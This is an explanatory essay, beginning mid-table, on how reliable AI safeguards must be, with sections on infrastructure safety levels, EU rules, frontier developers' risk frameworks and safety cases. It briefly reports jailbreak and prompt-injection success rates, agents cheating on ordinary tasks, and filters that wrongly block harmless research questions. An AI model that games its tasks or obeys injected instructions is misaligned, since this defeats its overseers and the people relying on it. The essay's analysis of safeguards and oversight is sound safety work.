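|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the pressure in a tank climbs dangerously once every ten years. If a burst would injure one worker, and the regulator tolerates that once in 500 years, the automatic shutdown must fail no more than one time in 50, which is SIL 1. If a burst of the same tank would poison a town, the regulator might tolerate it only once in 50,000 years, and the shutdown must then fail no more than one time in 5,000, which is SIL 3.

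A language model would have trouble meeting even modest safety integrity levels (SILs). METR's 50% time horizons describe tasks at which an agent fails half the time, while SIL 1 allows at most one failure in ten. At higher levels, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies takes about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. For a system in constant use at SIL 3, the same rule requires 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 3,400 years. Testers can accumulate those hours by running many copies of a model in parallel, but making the trials realistic is harder because the emergencies that matter are rare and some have never happened. CISA notes that such cases are difficult to capture in the data. An update to the model could also make the old results unreliable.

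Nobody certifies ordinary safety software by testing alone. The safety standard IEC 61508 also covers how the software was built, and calls for a written specification, reviewed code and a record linking each requirement to the part of the program that meets it. A developer can't produce that record for a language model, whose behavior comes from billions of learned numbers. Tools that explain a model's decisions might eventually fill some of the gap, but CISA calls it an open question whether they would be adequate for operational technology (OT). It concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

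The practical way around this is to leave the model uncertified and put certified equipment between it and the danger. An AI system may adjust the pressure to save energy, while a conventional shutdown, which the AI can't change, triggers at a fixed limit. This design is sensible, but the AI's mistakes can raise the standard the shutdown has to meet. If they cause pressure to climb dangerously once a year instead of once in ten years, the shutdown is needed ten times as often. In the example with the town, it must then fail no more than once in 50,000 emergencies, which raises the requirement from SIL 3 to SIL 4. A SIL 3 shutdown would no longer be adequate, even though the model has no safety role.

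### What nine security agencies advise

CISA published its guide on 3 December 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI, and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The agencies advise operators to understand AI, check whether they need it, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and failsafes. When checking whether they need AI, operators should ask whether an established technology would do the job before they choose a newer one.

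Some of CISA's most useful advice concerns suppliers. It wants operators to negotiate contracts that list a product's AI features, to ask whether the product can run without a constant internet connection, and to keep the ability to switch those features off. It also wants suppliers to tell customers when they find signs that an AI may give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Without such terms, a plant could acquire AI through a routine equipment upgrade without anyone there deciding to use it.

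CISA advises operators to limit what AI can do to equipment without a human in the loop, a person who takes part in the decision. It rightly urges extra care with systems that act directly, because a problem can escalate before staff notice it. But the person in the loop has to be able to judge the AI's recommendations, and someone who sees only the AI's own screen can't really check them before approving them. CISA suggests training staff to compare the AI's output with other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine.

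False alarms make checking harder. Suppose an operator has 100 generators, each with a 1% chance of developing a fault in a given month, and uses a model that detects 90% of faults but raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy machines. In an average month, the model would raise about one true alarm and five false ones, so staff would learn that most alarms are false. For this reason, CISA tells operators to compare false alarms with the rate of real faults, and warns that alarm errors distract people and can lead to more mistakes.

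The guide's worked example is less careful than its general advice. It describes a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early. Missing a failure could be much worse, particularly if engineers had cut back their own inspections because they trusted the forecasts.

Companies including BP, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks contributed to the guide, which probably makes it more practical. Following it is voluntary. CISA acknowledges that existing international AI standards mostly suit office computing, so an operator who wanted to prove that an AI system was safe to use in a plant would have little to measure it against.

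### Europe's delayed rules

The EU's AI Act imposes duties for high-risk AI systems, most of which fall on whoever supplies the finished system. These duties are separate from the Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission explains that a system is high-risk if its supplier intends it as a *safety component* in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This critical infrastructure category does not include hospitals and banks, though other parts of the Act cover some of the AI they use.

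The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* lists some of the draft's examples, including AI that adjusts traffic lights, AI that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges, and AI used as a pressure sensor in a water system.

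In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. A part now counts as one if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI intended solely for purposes such as convenience or better performance has no safety function under the regulation. A program that shifts electricity between districts to save money isn't intended for safety, but a bad enough error could cut the heating to a nursing home in January. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reads the new rules as still covering AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. That seems the better reading, although a supplier would benefit from arguing that its product only improves efficiency.

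A clearer gap is that the Act's explanatory text excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from the category. An AI system that only defends a power company's network would therefore not be covered, even if its failure let an attacker reach the controls.

The regulation also postponed the duties for infrastructure by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The EU said it did so because technical standards were late and member states had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. Systems already on the market by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A supplier that sells a single unit before then can keep selling identical units under the same exemption. Of these exempt systems, only those intended for public authorities have a final deadline to comply, 2 August 2030.

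This exemption suits a conventional controller, which may stay the same for 20 years. It is awkward for a product that depends on a language model, because the supplier may replace the model every few months. If a new model counts as a significant change, most such products will soon lose the exemption. If it doesn't, a product could keep its exemption even after a quite different model starts making its decisions.

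Even when the duties apply, they require suppliers to manage risks such as poor accuracy, unpredictable behavior and vulnerability to attack but, unlike safety integrity levels, set no maximum failure rate. Among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk in their own right, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can currently involve an outside assessor, so suppliers of AI for the water or power supply assess themselves. IEC 61508, by contrast, calls for assessors to be more independent as the possible harm grows.

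### Whether caution keeps the risk small

AI inside infrastructure is arguably a small danger for now. Plant operators adopt new technology slowly, partly because a mistake can kill their own colleagues. They can often still run valves and switches by hand, as they have for generations. Language models mostly stay on the office side of the network, the agencies have advised against letting them make safety decisions, and certification requirements would block most of them anyway. No language model is known to have caused a mass-casualty infrastructure failure.

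That case is fairly convincing for language models that directly control machinery. It is weaker for AI that only advises, since an engineer who acts on a false answer can do as much damage as a controller that acts alone. It also assumes that operators know what they have installed. CISA expects suppliers to sell increasingly capable devices whose AI can help engineer and modify controls, and even a cautious buyer can install one without realizing it. Health and finance are already ahead of the power industry in adopting AI, as the prescription trial and automated trading show.

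Operators' caution about adopting AI protects them much less when attackers use it. A water company that refuses to buy AI can still face an intruder who uses it. Manual controls help because staff can keep the water running while they shut out the intruder. This is a strong reason to maintain those controls whether or not a company uses AI.

The clean record is also weak evidence of safety, just as a decade without a successful biological attack would be. Even with the shared faults, the ten water companies in the example would have about a 99% chance of going ten years without all failing together. Operators can get better evidence by testing their manual fallback. A company could switch off its AI for a day each quarter, without warning the staff on shift, and record how long they take to restore normal service by hand. If that time grew from year to year, the manual controls would be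 protecting the company less than its managers believed.

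## How much safety a deployed system must demonstrate

An engineer designing an emergency shutdown system starts with how much harm people will tolerate and works out from that how reliable the equipment must be. Developers of frontier models mostly start by deciding which abilities would be dangerous. They then test each new model for those abilities, add safeguards if it has them, and judge whether the *residual risk*, the danger that remains, is acceptable. Their published frameworks describe the testing in detail but are vague about the final judgement.

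### From a test result to a release

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April, staff test a model before its first release outside the company to see how close it is to a *Critical Capability Level*, Google's term for its main capability thresholds. A model reaches the level for CBRN weapons if its help to people with low to medium resources causes additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google also sets a slightly lower alert threshold, because a model may improve between rounds of tests.

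If the model has reached the threshold, Google chooses two kinds of safeguard. Deployment safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, closing accounts and checking users' identities. Security measures protect the weights, because anyone who stole them could remove the other safeguards. For CBRN, Google recommends security strong enough to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state outsiders.

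Staff then test the safeguards by attacking them and assess the remaining risk in writing. They can consider how well the safeguards held, how many people will have access, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what other companies' models already allow. For a model that has reached a critical level, they must add a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Google releases the model only if an internal governance body accepts the risk, and later incidents can reopen that decision.

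Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, also from April 2026, rates each model's risk as moderate, high or critical before any safeguards. Meta may deploy a high-risk model only after safeguards have brought the risk down to moderate, and a critical rating also restricts further development. The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk makes the decision. If a model solves at least 75% of simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten tries at each, Meta provisionally rates its cybersecurity risk as high and holds the deployment until staff have tested the model on realistic challenges.

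The first version of Meta's framework, from February 2025, required Meta to stop developing any model rated critical risk and not to release any model rated high risk. The new version allows both development and release if the safeguards are sufficient. It also lowers the threshold for these ratings. A model previously had to "uniquely enable" an attack scenario, and now it generally only has to contribute substantially to one. More models will therefore need safeguards, but Meta is less firmly bound to halt development or release. Whether the public is safer depends on how strictly Meta judges the safeguards.

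OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, but that rule may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework. Anthropic has used limited release as a safeguard, offering Fable 5.2 to the public and reserving the less restricted Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations.

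The companies differ most over models they have not yet released. When a model reaches one of Google's misuse thresholds, Google has to protect the weights but does not need deployment safeguards until release. Its separate rules for models that might undermine human control do cover risky internal uses. The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test, which shows why those rules matter.

None of these frameworks sets a numerical limit on acceptable residual risk, such as a maximum number of expected deaths. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Two careful people could therefore read the same test results and reach opposite decisions, and an outsider could not tell which had applied the framework correctly.

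### Working back from the tolerated harm

Simple arithmetic can make the last step more definite. In the invented example of 20 groups attempting biological attacks, the formula for added risk gave 400 extra expected deaths a year. Safeguards reduce that number by denying help to some of the groups. If one group in ten still gets the help it wants, 40 expected deaths remain. The weakest acceptable safeguard therefore follows from a division:

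*largest share of attempts that may get through = tolerated deaths per year ÷ added deaths per year without safeguards*

If society tolerates one expected death a year, the share is 1 ÷ 400, or 0.25%. An "attempt" here means one group's whole effort to get help with an attack, however many questions it asks.

| Attempts per year | Added chance of success | Deaths per success | Added deaths per year | Share that may get through |
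|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 points | 10,000 | 400 | 0.25% |
| 40 | 0.2 points | 10,000 | 800 | 0.13% |
| 40 | 0.4 points | 10,000 | 1,600 | 0.06% |
| 40 | 0.4 points | 20,000 | 3,200 | 0.03% |

New abilities raise the standard that safeguards must meet. Autonomous agents could let more groups try an attack, a model that interprets photographs and laboratory data could make each attempt more likely to succeed, and a connection to a power grid or water plant could increase the number of deaths. If the number of groups, the chance of success and the number of deaths all doubled, the danger would be eight times as large, and the safeguards would have to be eight times as strict. On the scale engineers use for emergency shutdowns, the requirement would move from safety integrity level 2 to level 3. A safeguard that was good enough for a chatbot may therefore be far too weak for a system with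 all of these abilities, even if it works as well as before.

All the numbers are invented, and the real ones are very uncertain. Allowing for a rare pandemic raised the 400 expected deaths to about 4,400, which would cut the acceptable share to about 0.02%. A developer who can't estimate the danger to within a factor of ten can't know how strong the safeguards must be with any more precision.

The formula also makes the simplifying assumption that its factors are independent. Suppose two of the 20 groups are highly skilled and account for 300 of the 400 expected deaths. A safeguard that stopped only the other 18 groups would block 90% of the attempts but prevent only a quarter of the expected deaths. This could happen in practice because the people best able to carry out an attack may also be good at getting past safeguards. Developers therefore need to know how capable the attackers who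 get past a safeguard are, as well as how many there are.

The risk of theft also counts toward the tolerated number of deaths. If there is a 1% chance each year that thieves take the weights and every group obtains a copy without safeguards, the expected toll is four deaths a year, already four times the tolerated number. Releasing a dangerous model's weights is hard to justify for the same reason. Safeguards would stop almost none of the attempts to misuse it, so the release meets the standard only if the model adds almost no danger. Google allows for such a release if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

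### What safeguard tests measure

Meta is one of the few companies to publish figures for acceptable safeguards. As an illustration, it says it would require a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a test with questions relevant to biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods of attack. Meta may require more of a model that is more capable or more widely available.

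These shares are 80 and 240 times the 0.25% in the invented example, but they measure something different. One unsafe answer rarely gives an attacker everything they need. If a plan required ten answers and the attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting each one, they would get all ten only about 0.6% of the time. That protection disappears if they can repeat each request until it succeeds. Meta's percentages are therefore not enough to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable without estimates of how many answers an attacker needs and how many tries the company allows.

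Outside testers have started to publish comparable results for many models. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. It gives the chance that a single attempt, which can be one message or a longer conversation, breaks a model's safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. Each test has results for 54 models. The last two columns below convert the published rates, assuming that attempts are independent.

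| Model and test | Chance per attempt | Attempts for even odds | Chance within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | About 49 | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | About 12 | 99.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | About 11 | 99.8% |

Even at a 1.4% success rate, a persistent attacker would probably succeed eventually unless something else stopped them. The GAO's investigators succeeded with all four chatbots they tested. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan also found that chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure. Real attempts aren't independent, however, because attackers learn from their failures and a model may refuse some requests every time.

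To keep the overall share at 0.25% when each group can try 100 times, the chance of success per attempt would have to be about 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. No developer is likely to achieve that with refusals alone, so limiting the number of tries matters a great deal. Suppose each failed attempt has a 50% chance of getting the user banned. An attacker with a 1.4% chance of success per attempt would then succeed before being banned about 2.8% of the time. Stricter bans would lower that figure, but not below 1.4%, because the first attempt might work. Banned users can also open new accounts, which is one reason companies verify who their users are.

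The tracker also covers how agents behave, and the rankings change from test to test. According to iAfrica, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, did best against prompt injection, with attackers taking control 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. A single safety score would hide these differences, and a company choosing a model to read outside documents should look at different test results than a company worried about chemical weapons.

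Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and controls the findings. It also has a commercial tie to Nvidia, with which it has developed 12 new benchmarks, although Nvidia's poor result suggests that the company did not receive favourable treatment. None of the rates measures uplift, because a model may give a forbidden answer that would not help anyone build a weapon. Developers therefore have to combine these results with evidence about what the answers enable.

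### Adding layers of protection

Because one safeguard is rarely enough, developers use several. A model may refuse a request, a filter may block the answer, and staff who monitor accounts may notice a pattern of misuse. If each layer misses 10% of dangerous attempts and their failures are independent, only 0.1% of attempts get past all three (0.1³). That would meet the 0.25% standard, which no single layer would meet on its own.

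The layers usually share some weaknesses. For example, the model and the filter might both fail to recognise a dangerous request in an unfamiliar format. Suppose a tenth of the attempts that each layer misses get past all three. About 1.1% of all attempts then succeed, which is roughly 11 times the rate calculated by assuming that the layers fail independently, and more than four times what the standard allows. A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely help. A developer gains more from a layer that works differently, such as checking a customer's identity before granting access to advanced biology functions.

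Testers need to attack the complete system, because multiplying the results for separate layers assumes that the layers fail independently, and they may not. Testing the whole system takes many trials, since failures should be rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.25% of attempts get through, testers need about 1,200 realistic attempts without a single success, and for 0.03% they need almost 10,000. Automated attacks can supply that many attempts, but they may not resemble those of a human group that spends weeks on one project.

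Clean test results also become less reliable over time, because people find new methods of attack and the developer may update the model or give it new tools. Meta promises to update its published risk report if a model is involved in a major incident or moves from a closed service to an open release. This is useful because the old results would be weak evidence about a copy that anyone could alter.

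### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Test results need an argument to connect them to a decision, and a *safety case* provides one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries in which failures can kill people have used them for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

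In the invented example, the conclusion would be that releasing the model to the public adds no more than one expected death a year. The developer would have to support four claims:

- Without safeguards, the model would add at most 400 expected deaths a year. Uplift trials and threat models would be the evidence.
- The safeguards let through no more than 0.25% of dangerous attempts, as tests of the complete system would have to show.
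- Thieves will not obtain the weights. Security audits and simulated break-ins bear on this.
- If the safeguards weaken, the company will notice and repair them before attackers benefit. Records of past repairs would help to show it.

Writing the argument out makes its gaps easier to find. A critic can accept the tests and still object that the uplift trials used novices, while the attackers most likely to get through are experts. The 0.25% is also, strictly speaking, too high, because it leaves no room for the risk from theft or slow repairs.

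Uncertainty about whether a safety argument is correct can matter more than the risk it estimates. If the developer is 95% sure of each of the four claims and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 81%. If any false claim would bring back all 400 deaths a year, the remaining 19% would add about 74 expected deaths a year, far more than the one the argument allows. Few false claims would be that damaging, but the example shows why "probably right" is a weak standard for a safety case. To keep the added expected deaths below one a year, the chance of a complete failure would have to be below 0.25%.

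Companies already use the approach in part. Google requires a safety case when a model reaches a critical level, and Meta plans to prepare safety cases for loss of control before its models have the relevant abilities. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, quotes Anthropic's commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the most relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced those risks to acceptable levels. An affirmative case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Without one, a company could treat a lack of evidence of danger as permission to release a model.

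Safety cases have failed in other fields when nobody challenged them. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded three years later that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed it was safe anyway. An AI developer that has already announced a release date faces a similar temptation to assume its system is safe. The reviewer should therefore be someone who gains nothing from the release. Under Google's framework, however, the reviewing body is part of the company.

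### Compared with what?

A developer can measure how much danger a model adds by comparing it with a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's 2021 tools, or with whatever is available on the day of release, including rivals' models.

A sensible argument for using today's tools as the baseline is that an attacker whom Google turns away can use a rival's model if it already answers the same dangerous question. If nine in ten attackers would switch, Google's refusal prevents only a tenth of the harm, but it inconveniences every legitimate researcher who uses Google's model. A fixed baseline doesn't account for this, so it could lead a company to withhold a model even when doing so would hardly make anyone safer.

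This reasoning becomes a problem when many companies use it. Suppose 12 developers each release four models a year, and each model adds 0.9 expected deaths a year beyond the risk from what was already available. Every release passes a test that tolerates one added death a year, yet after a year the total has risen by about 43 expected deaths a year. This is the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about. If the test used a fixed baseline, the second release would fail, because the total would have reached 1.8.

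Google and Meta mix the two approaches. Google uses a world without generative AI as the baseline to decide whether a model has reached a threshold for misuse. But when it judges the residual risk, it may consider that another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. Google could therefore classify a model as dangerous and still release it with modest safeguards because a competitor's are worse. It may also accept weaker protection of the model's weights if that matches what other companies use.

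Meta covers only harms that an attacker could not cause using existing tools other than general-purpose AI. Yet it defines an uplift study as one whose comparison group can use existing AI models as well as textbooks and the internet. As those models improve, the comparison group does better, so the measured uplift can shrink even as the absolute danger grows.

OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework has a similar clause, with more conditions. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Such clauses are still risky, because two companies can each cite the other's lower standard to justify lowering their own, until neither has much protection left. California's SB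 53 rules out part of this excuse, because its test of marginal risk doesn't treat information as already available just because a rival's model reveals it.

Anthropic changed its policy in a similar direction in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone might only let a less careful one take the lead. However, leading developers are often close together, so Anthropic may rarely have the lead its policy requires for a pause. An early edition of METR's survey had found that company policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient, but Meta's and Anthropic's revisions both make a halt less likely.

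Some companies have paused despite competition. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its pause in September as a reason for common standards. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom, reports that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, though Anthropic said the decision had nothing to do with safety incidents.

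A fixed baseline is the better way to decide whether a model is dangerous, because the answer shouldn't depend on how careless other companies have been. The marginal comparison helps predict what one company can achieve by holding back, but it can't determine how much danger the whole industry should be allowed to create. No single developer can decide that either.

### Who should set the tolerance

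The example uses a tolerance of one death a year to keep the arithmetic simple. In other industries, public bodies have set real figures. Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed in 2001 that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if it exceeds one in 5,000 a year. Because the executive published this figure, people could argue about it. Without safeguards, the model in the example adds one successful attack every 25 years, so it would have to block 99.5% of attempts to meet the British figure. A regulator would probably want a stricter limit for an attack that killed 10,000 people.

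AI companies currently decide mostly for themselves how much safety a deployed system must demonstrate. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though it did not rule out regulation. Auditors can catch a company breaking its own rules, but they can do little about rules that are too lax unless someone else sets the standard they audit against.

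*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American proposal from November 2026, would have the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on a scale of hazard levels, with required safeguards for each. The scale would be modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and on the biosafety levels for laboratories, which require far stricter precautions for Ebola than for harmless bacteria. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish it.

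Federal examiners would also work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards while developers were still building them. This is an advantage over an audit after release, particularly for agents that can do damage during testing. The proposal limits examiners to national security and keeps them out of content moderation and business decisions. It would require defence contractors to disclose known risks, and companies that knowingly concealed serious ones could face civil penalties.

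A hazard scale would give every company the same standard, but the agencies would still have to choose the tolerance for each level. They would also have to keep the scale current as models improve. If the length of task that models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest estimate, it will roughly triple in the six months it takes to write the scale. Levels defined by what a model can do would stay useful longer than levels tied to particular tests.

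OpenAI's own proposal of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Its authors include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before each agreed threshold, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behavior. InfoCom reports that OpenAI considers the limit on superintelligence a decision for society, but that it left open how to enforce the limit and what role governments might have.

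OpenAI prefers to set the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. If only the developer can take the measurements, the developer would decide when the standard applies.

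Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed legislation on the pace of frontier development a few hours earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore agree that a common standard is necessary, though Amodei was more willing to have lawmakers write it. In a separate policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments.

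| Proposal | Who would set the standard | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Mainly the companies | Internal and external auditors |
| Letter published by ARI, September 2026 | Government | Mandatory independent auditors |
| Hazard scale, November 2026 | Federal agencies | Federal examiners inside the companies |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Developers, through shared standards | Left open |

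The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sent the letter in the table (ARI, 2026) with a coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. They asked the Senate to let the government set mandatory standards and to preserve the states' right to go further. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports on similar principles from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee.

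Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives their margins as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. AP notes that Trump dislikes anything that could hinder the industry. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, so a law he opposed would still need substantial Republican support. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster.

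Governments have good reason to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the people who could die in an attack have no say in a company's decision and get little of the profit. Companies should supply much of the evidence, since they know their models best. This would resemble aviation, where a manufacturer has to demonstrate that an aircraft is safe but doesn't decide how safe it must be.

### What stricter safeguards cost

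Every safeguard also blocks some people who mean no harm. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions a day, of which ten are dangerous, and a filter wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. The filter would block about 20,000 harmless questions a day to stop at most ten dangerous ones. Even an 85% cut in mistaken blocks, like Anthropic's in August, would leave 3,000 a day, including some questions from people working on vaccines.

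A tolerance that counts only deaths from attacks leaves out the deaths that result when safeguards slow research. If a stricter filter cut the expected deaths from attacks from 1 to 0.5 a year but slowed research that would have saved five lives, it would do more harm than good. This objection is much weaker when safeguards are poor. If 20% of dangerous attempts got through in the main example, 80 expected deaths would remain, and cutting those to one would be worth losing five lives to slower research. The harm from slowing research is therefore a good reason to accept an imperfect safeguard, but not one that fails often.

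Giving trusted users more access can reduce the loss on both sides. Meta sees benefits in letting vetted researchers use a model's chemical and biological capabilities with fewer restrictions, much as Anthropic does with Mythos. But a large university can complete the vetting paperwork more easily than a small laboratory in a poor country, and an approved insider could misuse the access.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the necessary measures are closer at hand and less sweeping than either side of the debate suggests. The safeguard calculation supports part of that view. If better screening of DNA orders halved the added chance that an attack succeeds, the model would add 200 expected deaths instead of 400, and the share of attempts that can be allowed through would double to 0.5%. Measures outside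 the model can reduce the need for strict limits on it, but only once they are in place.

Meta acknowledges that benefits are also hard to measure, but it still wants to weigh them against the risks. Google describes its approach as "balancing safety with innovation". Weighing benefits is reasonable in principle, since a rule that ignored them would forbid almost every useful technology. But a company earns revenue from a release and bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it has a motive to overstate the benefits. It could reduce suspicion of this by publishing its estimates of the benefits and risks before each release, so that outsiders could compare them with what happened.
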